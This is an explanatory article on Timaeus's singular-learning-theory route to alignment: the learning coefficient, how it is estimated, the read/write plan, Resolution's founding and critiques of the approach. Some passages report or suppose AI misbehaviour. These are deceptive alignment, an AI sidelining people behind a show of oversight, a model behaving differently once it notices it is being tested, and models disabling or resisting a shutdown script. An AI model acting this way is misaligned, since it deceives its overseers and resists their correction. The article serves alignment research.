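# Timaeus's developmental interpretability and its proposed route to AI alignment

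## Singular learning theory and the learning coefficient

Developmental interpretability studies how a neural network's internal structure forms during training. Timaeus, a research group that started in October 2023, pursues it as a route to AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Its researchers measure how changes to a network's parameters affect its error, and use this to infer how the training data shaped the network's internal structure. They then hope to do the reverse, choosing data that will produce the structure they want. In June 2026, Timaeus and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute founded a new organisation, Sequent, now called Resolution.

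The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. The theory covers models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The main quantity Timaeus takes from it is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the data constrain a trained network's parameters. Most of the group's other tools use the same kind of sampling that is used to estimate the LLC.

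### Parameters, loss and the posterior

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. The network's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. If a language model assigns the correct next word a probability of 0.5, its loss on that word is 0.69; if it assigns a probability of 1, the loss is 0. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, using a small batch of examples at each step.

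Bayesian learning, by contrast, keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the parameters instead of settling on one. It starts from a prior, the distribution before any data arrive, and multiplies the weight of each setting w by the probability of the data under w. For n examples with average loss L(w), that probability is exp(−nL(w)). The result, rescaled to sum to one, is the posterior. Because n is in the exponent, small differences in loss become very large differences in weight as n grows. A gap of 0.01 in loss changes the relative weight by a factor of about 2.7 after 100 examples and e¹⁰⁰ after 10,000.

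Nobody trains a large network this way. The idea that gradient descent ends up at the settings the posterior favours is a hypothesis with some evidence behind it, as Wang and Murfet (2026) acknowledge in *Patterning*.

### Why neural networks are singular

Suppose a model with two parameters, u and v, predicts a number from two inputs as u·x₁ + v·x₂, and the correct answer is always zero, plus some noise. If the two inputs vary independently in the training data, the loss is u² + v² apart from constants, and only u = v = 0 minimizes it. If the two inputs are equal in every training example, the prediction depends only on the sum u + v. The loss becomes (u + v)², so u = 5, v = −5 does as well as u = v = 0, as does every other point on the line u + v = 0. These settings all have the same training loss, but they make different predictions on a new input where x₁ and x₂ differ.

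Statisticians call a model regular if it meets two conditions. Different parameter settings must give different predictions, and the Fisher information must be positive in every direction. The Fisher information is a matrix that measures how fast the predictions change as the parameters move in each direction. A model that fails either condition is singular. The toy model is regular when its inputs are independent. When the inputs are equal, it fails both conditions, because moving the parameters along the line doesn't change the predictions.

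Networks also fail for more ordinary reasons. Many of them use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights going into a ReLU and halving the weights coming out doesn't change the function the network computes. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives another example, in which the weights coming out of a unit are all zero, so the weights going in can take any value without changing the function. According to *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020), the Fisher information in feedforward ReLU networks is degenerate at every non-trivial setting of the weights.

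### The LLC as a rate of shrinking

Start from a trained setting w₀ that sits at a local minimum of the loss. Around it lies a region of settings that are nearly as good, those whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than some small tolerance ε. Write V(ε) for the volume of that region. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC, written λ, as the exponent of the shrinking:

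V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

(In some cases a power of log(1/ε) multiplies the right-hand side.) The toy model makes this concrete.

With loss u² + v², the region where the loss is at most ε is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces the area by the same factor. In a regular model with d parameters, the same argument gives λ = d/2, with each parameter contributing one half.

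With loss (u + v)², the good region is a strip along the line u + v = 0. As the tolerance ε falls, only the strip's width shrinks, in proportion to √ε, so λ = 1/2. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the area by only a factor of 10. The data constrain just one combination of the two parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses this loss as an illustration.

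A direction can also lie between constrained and free. If the loss rises as u⁴, it is very flat near the minimum, and the good settings are those with |u| below ε^(1/4), so that direction contributes 1/4. A loss of u² + v⁴ therefore has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A direction that has no effect on the loss contributes 0. When the loss is a sum of this kind, one can read the LLC as a count of the constrained directions, with flatter ones counting for less. This reading fails when parameters multiply each other. Lau and colleagues give the example u²v⁴, whose LLC is 1/4. The loss is tiny wherever v is close to zero, whatever the value of u, and the flatter direction alone sets the exponent.

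Making a loss steeper by a constant factor does not change its LLC. The losses u² and 100u² both have an LLC of 1/2, because the second region is ten times narrower but shrinks at the same rate. The LLC therefore differs from older measures of how "flat" a minimum is, which are based on curvature.

Each time the tolerance halves, the volume falls by a factor of 2^λ, so λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting with half the error. In this sense a lower LLC means a simpler solution, but only relative to a particular model. Lau and colleagues built an example in which the solution with the lower LLC is far more complicated by any ordinary standard. Their model has one parameter w and outputs w⁸ times the identity function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The identity function has an LLC of 1/2, and the lookup table has an LLC of 1/16. They admit that the example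 is contrived and suspect that real networks behave better, but they offer no proof.

The LLC also depends on the data. The same toy model had an LLC of 1 when its inputs varied independently and 1/2 when they moved together. In a regular model, the exponent stays at d/2 for any data. Timaeus's plan to steer networks through their training data relies on this dependence.

### From volume to free energy

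Before normalisation, the posterior weight of a neighbourhood of a solution w₀ is the integral of exp(−nL(w)) over that neighbourhood, weighted by the prior. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of this integral, so lower free energy means higher posterior probability.

One can see roughly what F must be from the volume law. A setting whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by much more than 1/n has next to no weight compared with w₀, because the exponential crushes it. Settings within about 1/n of the minimum count almost in full. The integral is therefore about exp(−nL(w₀)) times the volume V(1/n), and that volume scales as n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives

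F ≈ n·L(w₀) + λ·log n

Watanabe proved this rigorously under technical conditions; the terms left out grow no faster than log log n. The first term measures fit and the second is a charge for complexity. (An exact identity holds as well, which *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out: free energy equals n times the average training loss under the posterior, plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior.)

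For a regular model, λ is d/2, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models that penalizes each parameter by half a log n. Murfet and colleagues point out that one should almost never choose a deep network by this criterion, since d is so large, but its derivation assumes a regular model. In a singular model that can represent the true distribution, λ is at most d/2 and may be far smaller. It can even fall as the parameter count rises. Lau and colleagues calculated from a known formula that λ decreases as layers are added to deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with nothing non-linear between them.

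The same coefficient also determines how well Bayesian prediction generalizes. Averaging predictions over the whole posterior gives an expected error of λ/n, to leading order, on new examples from the same source. This result covers only the averaged prediction; for a single best-fitting parameter setting, which is closer to what ordinary training produces, Murfet and colleagues give a different constant, generally larger than λ.

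### Internal model selection

Suppose a network has two candidate solutions, A and B, each with its own neighbourhood in parameter space. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the logarithm of the posterior odds in favour of A:

log odds ≈ n·(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A)·log n

If the losses are equal, the first term vanishes and the posterior favors the solution with the lower LLC, by odds that grow as n raised to the difference in LLC. Watanabe calls this internal model selection. A single network contains, in effect, several competing models, and the posterior selects among them.

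When A is simpler but less accurate, the loss term favors B and the LLC term favors A. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) derive that A is preferred as long as n/log n is less than the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss. They worry about the case where A is a simple, misaligned solution and B is the complicated one that the developers intended.

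If A's loss is 0.01 higher than B's and its LLC is 10 lower, the ratio of the LLC difference to the loss difference is 1,000. With natural logarithms, n/log n reaches 1,000 at about n = 9,100.

| Training examples | Charge to A for its higher loss | Saving to A from its lower LLC | Log odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69.1 | +59.1 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 85.2 | +35.2 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 91.0 | +1.0 |
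| 10,000 | 100 | 92.1 | −7.9 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99.0 | −101.0 |

The posterior switches abruptly from A to B, favouring A by roughly three to one at 9,000 examples and B by about 2,700 to one at 10,000. The exact crossing point is less certain than the table suggests, because the approximation drops smaller terms. If those terms favoured A by 5 units, the crossing would move up by about 560 examples. The accurate solution would still win with enough data, because n grows faster than log n, but before that the posterior may favour a simpler one.

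### Estimating the LLC

The learning coefficient is hard to compute exactly. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) present what they believe is the first algorithm that finds it exactly for any polynomial loss in two parameters. Researchers have to estimate it for networks with millions of parameters.

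The estimator of Lau and colleagues rests on a simple idea: jiggle the parameters around w₀ and see how much the loss goes up. A tightly constrained solution suffers more from the jiggling than a loosely constrained one. In symbols,

estimated λ = nβ × (average of L(w) − L(w₀))

where the average runs over settings w drawn from a modified posterior, with density proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w₀|²). Two numbers in it need explaining.

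The inverse temperature β sets how much weight the fit to the data gets in sampling. At β = 1 it gets full weight, as in the ordinary posterior, and smaller values make draws with higher loss more likely. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n because Watanabe showed that at this temperature n times the average loss agrees with the free energy in its leading terms. Subtracting n·L(w₀) leaves λ·log n, and multiplying by β gives λ.

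The localisation strength γ sets how strongly the draws are pulled towards w₀. Without this pull, they could drift to another solution, and the estimate would no longer describe the one that training found.

The formula gives the right answers in the small cases from before. If the loss is u² and the spring is negligible, u follows a bell curve whose mean square is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. If the loss is u⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. A free direction adds nothing. The spring distorts the count somewhat. According to a formula in Ji and colleagues, a direction with curvature μ contributes ½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ), so directions with curvature well below γ/(nβ) contribute almost nothing. With a million examples and γ = 1, that threshold is about 0.000014.

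That leaves the problem of drawing settings from a distribution over millions of dimensions. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) does this with a small change to ordinary training:

1. Begin at the trained setting w₀.
2. Pick a small random batch of examples and compute the gradient of the loss on it, scaled up by nβ.
3. Take a small step downhill along that gradient, together with a small pull back towards w₀ of strength γ.
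4. Add random Gaussian noise to every parameter, with a variance matched to the step size.
5. Record the loss on the batch and go back to step 2, thousands of times over.
6. Throw away the early part of the run, before the loss has levelled off, and average the rest. Subtract the loss at w₀ and multiply by nβ.

The noise keeps pushing the parameters toward higher loss, while the gradient brings them back down. If the steps are small and the run is long, the share of time the parameters spend in each region approaches that region's probability, so an average over the run approximates an average over the distribution. Each step takes about as much computation as a training step. For deep linear networks of around 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues ran 50,000 steps and kept only the last tenth.

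The estimate depends a good deal on the sampler's settings. If the step size is too small, the run never levels off and the estimate is too low. Too large a step size makes the arithmetic unstable, so the estimate is too high or the run diverges. If γ is too large, the pull toward w₀ outweighs the loss and the estimate no longer reflects the network. Estimates can even be negative when the run finds parameters with a lower loss than w₀. In deep linear networks, where theory supplies the true values, the estimates closely matched them, but Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that SGLD is not guaranteed to converge. For other networks, Lau and colleagues advise comparing LLCs between similar models and giving little weight to the absolute values.

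### Attention heads and the induction circuit

Researchers can also measure a refined LLC by varying only the parameters in one part of the network during sampling, computing the loss on only one kind of data, or both. In language models, that part is often an attention head.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of one) in the text. Each layer reads these lists, computes an update and adds it to them. An attention head is a part of a layer that carries information between tokens. At each position, it assigns weights to the tokens so far and copies in information from those with high weight. Pythia-1B, a small public model that Ji and colleagues studied, has 16 layers with eight heads each.

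Heads in different layers can work together. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, the circuit raises the probability of "Curie". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes the two heads involved. The first, in an earlier layer, copies into each token's list some information about the token before it, so the list for "Curie" now records that "Marie" came before it. The second, the induction head proper, acts at the later "Marie". It uses that record to find "Curie" and copies it forward as the prediction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because the lists for "Curie" and the second "Marie" initially have nothing in common that a head could match.

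These are ordinary attention heads that learn this function during training, without anyone designing them for it. When researchers disable them in small attention-only models, the models get worse at using earlier text to predict later text, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The heads also form abruptly, at the same point in training when that ability sharply improves. Researchers can therefore identify when the circuit forms and check whether the LLC changes at the same time.

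## Timaeus's argument for reaching alignment through training data

Singular learning theory became part of an alignment plan in mid-2023, when its researchers and people working on AI alignment held a two-week summit. The Topos Institute (2023), a mathematical research institute, announced that it would stream a week of introductory lectures, along with an outline of how the theory might apply to alignment. The plan began as a way to detect important changes in a network during training, and by 2025 it had become a way to choose training data that produces the right kind of network.

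### From phase transitions to reading and writing

In July 2023, participants in the summit published an outline of an approach they called developmental interpretability. They proposed to study neural networks as they form, whereas most research on the insides of networks takes apart finished ones. They would focus on phase transitions, which are sudden changes in what a network does and how it does it. One of their main examples was the induction circuit, which forms abruptly. They expected transitions to be common, and easy to spot because measurable quantities change sharply when they occur. They also hoped that different networks would go through similar transitions, much as all mice have the same arrangement of organs.

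The safety case was that developers who could detect transitions would at least know when and where to look for problems. Between transitions, a network changes slowly enough for an observer to extrapolate its behaviour, but as one commenter on the outline pointed out, extrapolation fails at a transition. In the best case, a developer could catch a model as it became deceptive, and then intervene or abort the training run.

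The outline, however, distinguished two meanings of "phase transition." In singular learning theory, it is a jump of the posterior from one region to another as the data accumulate, like the switch from solution A to solution B at about 9,100 examples. In ordinary training, it is an abrupt change in a single network during training. The outline conjectured that most of the abrupt changes people had seen in training were also transitions in the Bayesian sense, since the geometry of the loss shapes both. In the discussion under *Announcing Timaeus*, the post that launched the group that October, a defender of the approach conceded that the link was not obvious but thought the theory supplied one.

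Timaeus started with four people and $145,000. Four months later, it reported that its researchers and their collaborators had found previously hidden transitions in two small transformers, a 3-million-parameter language model and a 50,000-parameter network trained on linear regression. The transitions showed up in the LLC but were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, so the group began to call them "developmental stages", a term from biology.

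This weakened the original safety case. If a stage can unfold slowly, it need not be a point where extrapolation fails, and researchers can't rely on an abrupt change to detect it. The case still rested on the claims that enough of the important structure forms in distinct stages and that measurements of geometry can find those stages. In the same update, the group called developmental interpretability "a first step, not the end goal".

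The goal became clearer over the following year. In an interview, AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), the group's executive director, Jesse Hoogland, said one possible use of the theory was to work out when a model's benchmark score predicts its behaviour after release. In its review of 2024, Timaeus then divided its alignment work into "reading" and "writing", and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues used the same terms in their position paper.

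Reading means inferring a network's internal structure from measurements. Timaeus first used one LLC for the whole network, then refined LLCs for particular heads and kinds of text, and had begun developing susceptibilities, which measure how a model responds to small changes in its data. Writing, which the group also calls patterning, means choosing data so that a desired structure forms. Timaeus expected the benefits of writing to take more than two years, though it hoped to show concrete safety improvements in current models within six to twelve months. In this version of the plan, developmental stages serve less as warning signs and more as evidence of how data produces structure.

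### Why training performance is not enough

The argument for this plan starts from the fact that training data often fail to single out one solution, which statisticians call underspecification. The toy model has this problem when its two inputs are always equal in training. The settings u = v = 0 and u = 5, v = −5 then fit the data equally well, but on a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 5. Inspecting the parameters distinguishes the two settings, even though no test on examples like the training ones can.

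Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hold that large networks have the same problem, and that they behave differently on new inputs because their internal algorithms and representations differ. The most worrying case for alignment researchers is deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to be aligned during training and behaves differently later.

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes two problems. First, networks can reach the same loss by different internal means, so developers do not fully control which kind of network training produces. He proposes to address this by better understanding how to choose the training data. Second, networks can behave identically in training and then diverge in use, so developers cannot tell from behaviour alone which kind they have. For this problem he proposes interpretability.

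Hoogland argues that data is the thing to control because developers align models with the same techniques they use to make them capable, changing mostly the data.

| Technique | Data used for capability | Data used for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | Text from the internet | Demonstrations of helpful or harmless behaviour |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs | Automatic checks of answers in maths and coding | People's preferences between outputs |
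| Having a model revise its own training data | Maths and coding problems | A written set of moral principles |

When a listener asked why data mattered more than computing power or memory, Hoogland replied that training one architecture on different datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations. He added that the architecture has to be expressive enough and the optimiser has to start off properly. The similarity is disputed, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who also rely on it, cite a study that argues against it.

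This argument works only if "data" is defined broadly. In reinforcement learning, developers choose the tasks and rewards, but the model produces the outputs it then learns from, so it partly generates its own training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledged this as a further challenge and expected reinforcement learning to become a much larger part of training. In a spring 2026 hiring notice, Timaeus listed extending singular learning theory to reinforcement learning among its research projects.

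Even well-chosen data may not produce an aligned model, because internal model selection can favour a simple, misaligned solution over an aligned one with lower loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that the aligned solution is the more complicated one, because human values are full of exceptions and edge cases. A model trained on thousands of pages of specifications might comply with most of them by using a rule of thumb that takes fewer effective parameters. Compressing a finished model to run on a phone would also favour the simpler solution, because compression gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

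They also worry about patterns that really are in the data. Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any purpose, and a model might learn to pursue them. A superhuman AI might also learn that people make worse decisions than it does, and quietly sideline them while keeping up the appearance of human oversight. This is plausible, but they do not measure whether an aligned solution in a large model has a higher LLC than a misaligned one. Their evidence about existing models is that further fine-tuning can easily undo safety training, and they infer from this that safety training made only shallow changes.

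Hoogland argues for developing theory now by comparing AI to steam power. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, decades before thermodynamics explained steam engines. The committee did not need thermodynamics to make these recommendations, so one could instead conclude that AI safety does not need theory yet. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that theory became necessary for safety as engineers pushed engines to more extreme pressures and temperatures, and they expect advanced AI to be similar.

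### The S4 correspondence

Timaeus calls its account of how data produces behaviour the S4 correspondence, after four kinds of structure: the statistical patterns in the training data, the shape of the loss landscape (the loss as a function of all the parameters), the path that training takes, and the algorithms inside the finished network. The data and the architecture determine the landscape. The landscape and the optimiser determine the path, and the path determines which algorithms the network ends up with. Those algorithms determine how it behaves on new inputs.

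When the toy model's inputs vary independently, the loss is a bowl with its bottom at u = v = 0, and training ends there wherever it starts. When the inputs are always equal, the loss is (u + v)², a valley with a flat floor. Gradient descent changes u and v by equal amounts at every step, so the difference between them never changes. A run that starts at u = 3, v = 1 therefore ends at u = 1, v = −1, and a run that starts at u = v = 1 ends at u = v = 0. Both runs end with zero excess loss, but on the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.

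A developer who wanted the second solution could get it without editing the parameters directly, by adding some examples in which the inputs differ. The valley floor would then no longer be flat, and only u = v = 0 would minimise the loss. This is a small example of writing, and it is easy because the whole landscape is visible and the right solution is known.

In experiments on small language models, Timaeus and its collaborators have traced parts of the correspondence, matching patterns in text, such as common word sequences, nested brackets and repeated passages, with stages in training and with particular attention heads in the finished model. In its review of 2024, the group said these results confirmed the theory's basic predictions but did not establish whether the methods would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or whether they would make anyone safer.

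Reading means inferring a network's algorithms from its loss landscape. It relies on what Hoogland calls structural Bayesianism, the hypothesis that the geometry of the loss around a network reflects the algorithms the network has learned. His example is a ReLU whose input is always negative, so it always outputs zero. The weights leaving that unit can change without affecting the loss, and these free directions in the landscape lower the LLC. Timaeus's most ambitious hope was to read program features such as recursion and error correction directly from the geometry.

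Writing means working backwards from the algorithms to the data. Hoogland suggests researchers might manage this "partially", and he also presents the S4 correspondence as a hypothesis.

Working backwards from measurements to their causes is only possible if different causes produce different measurements. A single LLC is far from enough to tell causes apart. For example, the losses u² and (u + v)² both have an LLC of 1/2, though the first has a single best setting and the second has a whole line of them. This is a good reason for Timaeus's move from one number per network to many measurements, taken on different components and different data.

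### Seven claims the plan depends on

For the full plan to deliver aligned AI systems, all of the following have to be true:

1. Networks with the same training performance can differ inside, and the differences affect how they behave on new inputs.
2. Training data largely decides which internal structure a network gets, and developers control enough of that data.
3. What singular learning theory proves about the Bayesian posterior holds, at least approximately, for networks trained by gradient descent.
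4. The geometry of the loss around a trained network reflects the algorithms it has learned, and researchers can measure that geometry in the largest models.
5. Researchers can work out from the measurements which structures a network contains and which data produced them.
6. Researchers can start from a wanted structure and find data that produces it, without producing harmful structures as well.
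7. Somebody knows which structures lead to aligned behaviour, and those structures keep doing so in deployment and in more capable models.

If each of the seven claims had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all seven would be true about one time in five. The claims are not independent, and nobody has good probabilities for them, but the calculation gives some idea of how confident we would need to be in each claim to be confident in the whole plan.

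The first claim is the best supported. The toy model shows that it can happen, though how often it matters in practice remains an open question. The second claim is plausible for models that learn from a fixed body of text, but harder to judge for models that learn from their own actions.

On the third, Hoogland concedes a gap between the Bayesian theory and real training. His approach is to derive predictions from the theory and test them on real networks. If the claim were false, the LLC and related tools might still be useful for measurement, but researchers would have to justify each use by experiment and could no longer rely on the theorem that ties the learning coefficient to generalisation.

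For the fourth, Timaeus reported in its review of 2024 that it had scaled its methods to models with billions of parameters. A few hundred samples from a handful of runs often gave consistent estimates, and the number of samples needed grew much more slowly than model size. This answers a worry about how much compute the methods need, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because consistent estimates can still be wrong.

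The plan could also partly succeed. If the first five claims held and the last two failed, developers would still have roughly what the 2023 outline promised: a way to see what had formed inside a model and when. To control what forms, they would also need the sixth claim to hold. The seventh differs in kind because it concerns what people want from a model, which can't be settled by a theory of how networks learn.

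### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus grew from six people in early 2024 to eight a year later, with about $2.5 million in funding for 2025. Daniel Murfet, who had been a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, left academia in early 2025 to direct the group's research, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile on the site of MATS, an AI safety training programme. By spring 2026 Timaeus had about 20 people and hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London. Its two main research programmes were patterning and spectroscopy, the group's newer name for reading structure from susceptibilities.

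In June 2026, the leaders of Timaeus and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team started a nonprofit called Sequent. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* in the middle of the month, under the founders' slogan, "alignment is not on track". Two weeks after the launch, the founders renamed it Resolution because a formal verification startup was already called Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). The new name refers partly to resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry.

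Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the organisation, and its research directors report to him. Hoogland, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden, who ran engineering at Timaeus, are on the founding team, and other Timaeus researchers have joined them. Timaeus's leadership and much of its research have therefore moved to Resolution. Whether Timaeus still exists as a separate legal entity is unclear.

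Resolution then announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that had also supported Timaeus. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The base grant is more than forty times Timaeus's funding for 2025, though the figures are not directly comparable because the grant is not tied to a single year and pays for much more than singular learning theory. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. It confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

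Singular learning theory has a smaller place at Resolution, the new organisation, than it had at Timaeus. In their launch announcement, the founders listed five research areas of interest and put singular learning theory under one of them, learning theory, alongside other theories of deep learning. They plan to pursue many approaches at once because they know of none that is highly likely to succeed alone. They want to understand deep learning better, but do not aim to understand it completely or to prove safety guarantees for neural networks.

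They also wrote that the Timaeus approach might supply "the knobs", meaning knowledge of when to intervene in training to have the most influence on a model's behaviour. They said it would not supply the settings, meaning what that behaviour should be. In 2025, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, including Hoogland and Murfet, had written of moving gradually towards "direct programming of model behavior". The 2026 statement is compatible with that hope, but it implies that a large part of the seventh claim depends on work in a different field.

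That field is scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. One proposal is to have two AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. Resolution's founders expect such methods to show how the knobs should be set, but they think scalable oversight also needs learning theory. They point out that a debate might have a safe outcome in theory and still be useless if practical training never reaches that outcome.

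## Objections to the route as a whole

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) outlined an approach organised around phase transitions. Around the end of 2024, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, reviewed the outline for the forum LessWrong. She called it one of the most interesting alignment agendas because it tries to understand deep learning directly and has a mathematical tool that may suit the job. She thought it might also complement her own learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She had reservations, which she called minor, about what Timaeus was using its mathematical tool to explain and what the tool still lacked.

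### Generalisation before phase transitions

Kosoy would focus on generalisation, whether or not networks learn in sudden jumps, because an alignment method has to generalise correctly with the data and computing power that developers actually have. She wants to know which conditions guarantee this, or at least rule out catastrophic failures.

She thinks such a theory might also help to infer people's values from their behaviour, or at least to define those values precisely, if the learning process through which human values produce behaviour generalises by similar rules. That would bring some mathematics to the last of the plan's seven claims, about knowing which structures lead to aligned behaviour.

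According to Kosoy, singular learning theory is missing two things. One is a link between ideal Bayesian learning, which requires too much computation to carry out, and algorithms that can run in practice. She suggests extending the theory to stochastic gradient descent or to a practical sampler, and finding a geometric quantity that gives the sampler's running time, much as the learning coefficient gives the amount of data needed. With a learning coefficient of 50, for example, the λ/n rule gives an expected error of 0.01 after 5,000 examples, but it doesn't give the number of computational steps needed to reach that error.

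The number of steps can be enormous. In the earlier example with solutions A and B, the posterior probability of B at 10,000 examples is about 2,700 times that of A. Suppose that every path from A to B passes through settings with a loss 0.01 above A's. A sampler that starts at A would then need something like e¹⁰⁰ steps to reach B, so in practice it would stay at A, the much less probable solution. Large networks may well have easier paths between solutions, but that has to be shown for networks specifically.

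The other missing piece is an account of what makes neural networks special. The theory applies to singular models in general, most of which nobody would want to train. Kosoy would like to know why transformers work so well, or how the learning coefficient of a particular architecture relates to measures of simplicity that have some independent justification. The contrived model of Lau and colleagues, in which a random lookup table has a lower LLC than the identity function, shows why this matters. If she had both pieces, she wrote, singular learning theory would become the theory for understanding deep learning. (Joar Skalse, another alignment researcher, has criticised the theory on more technical grounds.)

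Murfet had already partly replied in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He agreed that studying training with these tools was quite speculative in mid-2023, but said that a year of experiments had made it much less so, at least for stages of development. He also described the core problem of alignment as one of generalisation. In his account, some patterns in data, such as arithmetic, are deep in the sense that they explain a great many examples. Reasoning and planning may also be deep patterns, while the behaviour that developers add through safety training may be shallower. If networks retain deep patterns better than shallow ones when conditions change, they will keep their capabilities but may lose their alignment.

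Some evidence supports part of this picture. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work on deep linear networks, which learn the patterns that account for most of the variation in the data earlier and more robustly than other patterns. It is much less clear whether this applies to planning and honesty in a large language model. When the host, Daniel Filan, said it wasn't obvious how singular learning theory would help, Murfet answered that researchers would need new geometric quantities to measure how well each structure in a network survives changes in the data. He called this a motivating story without much support yet.

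Murfet and Kosoy mostly agree on the goal, and Timaeus's later move away from sudden transitions brought it closer to Kosoy's position. They differ on what to do next, since Kosoy asks for mathematics that covers practical algorithms, while Murfet was building measurements on the existing theory.

### Simpler ways to study a network

Researchers don't need singular learning theory to study how a network develops. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* acknowledges in a footnote that Naomi Saphra had already proposed much the same idea. She advised applying whatever method one uses on a finished model to copies saved at several points in training. Several public families of language models, including Pythia, come with such copies.

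Saphra's proposal raises the question of what the theory adds, though she did not offer it as an objection. When a commenter brought up her proposal in 2023, Hoogland replied that the main difference was Timaeus's emphasis on phase transitions as the theory describes them. That answer is weaker now that the group relies less on transitions, and the case for the theory depends more on whether researchers can use the LLC and susceptibilities to find things they would miss with other methods.

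A more sweeping challenge comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that takes trained networks apart to find the algorithms inside. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had given up the field's most ambitious goal, which was to reverse-engineer a network almost completely. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarized Nanda's view by saying that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

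Nanda's team set out its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It argues that researchers fool themselves easily, so they should test their work on a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a real safety goal. It also recommends trying simple methods first. The team favours exploratory work too, but suggests checking after about two weeks whether it is leading anywhere.

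Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests its rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at noticing when it was in a test and was behaving accordingly. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal activity that went with noticing tests, and subtracted it. The rate rose to about 8%. (The direction might have contained something related to misalignment and so caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal, but Nanda's team doubts this.)

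This simple method did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, on which the team had spent much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, which researchers hope to interpret. The team had made its autoencoders reproduce the original activity more accurately, which is the standard measure, but hadn't learned what level of accuracy would be good enough. It had also predicted that classifiers built on these features would stay more accurate on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. But autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's hidden goal.

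In another case, the team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They never had to look inside the network. (Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted.)

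None of this is a direct criticism of Timaeus. Nanda's team mentions singular learning theory only to say that it would be "fantastic" if it produced a complex method that verifiably worked, and adds in a footnote that very complex techniques are often impractical on frontier models in production. But much of Timaeus's work would fare poorly by their standards. They hold research on toy models and tiny language models to a higher bar, because such models may have quirks that do not carry over. Their example of a tiny model, GPT-2 Small, is about forty times the size of the 3-million-parameter model in which Timaeus reported developmental stages. In early 2024, Timaeus itself listed among its main uncertainties whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models.

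The team's central lesson from autoencoders also applies to the LLC. Estimating it more accurately, or on a larger model, is progress only if an accurate estimate helps with something else.

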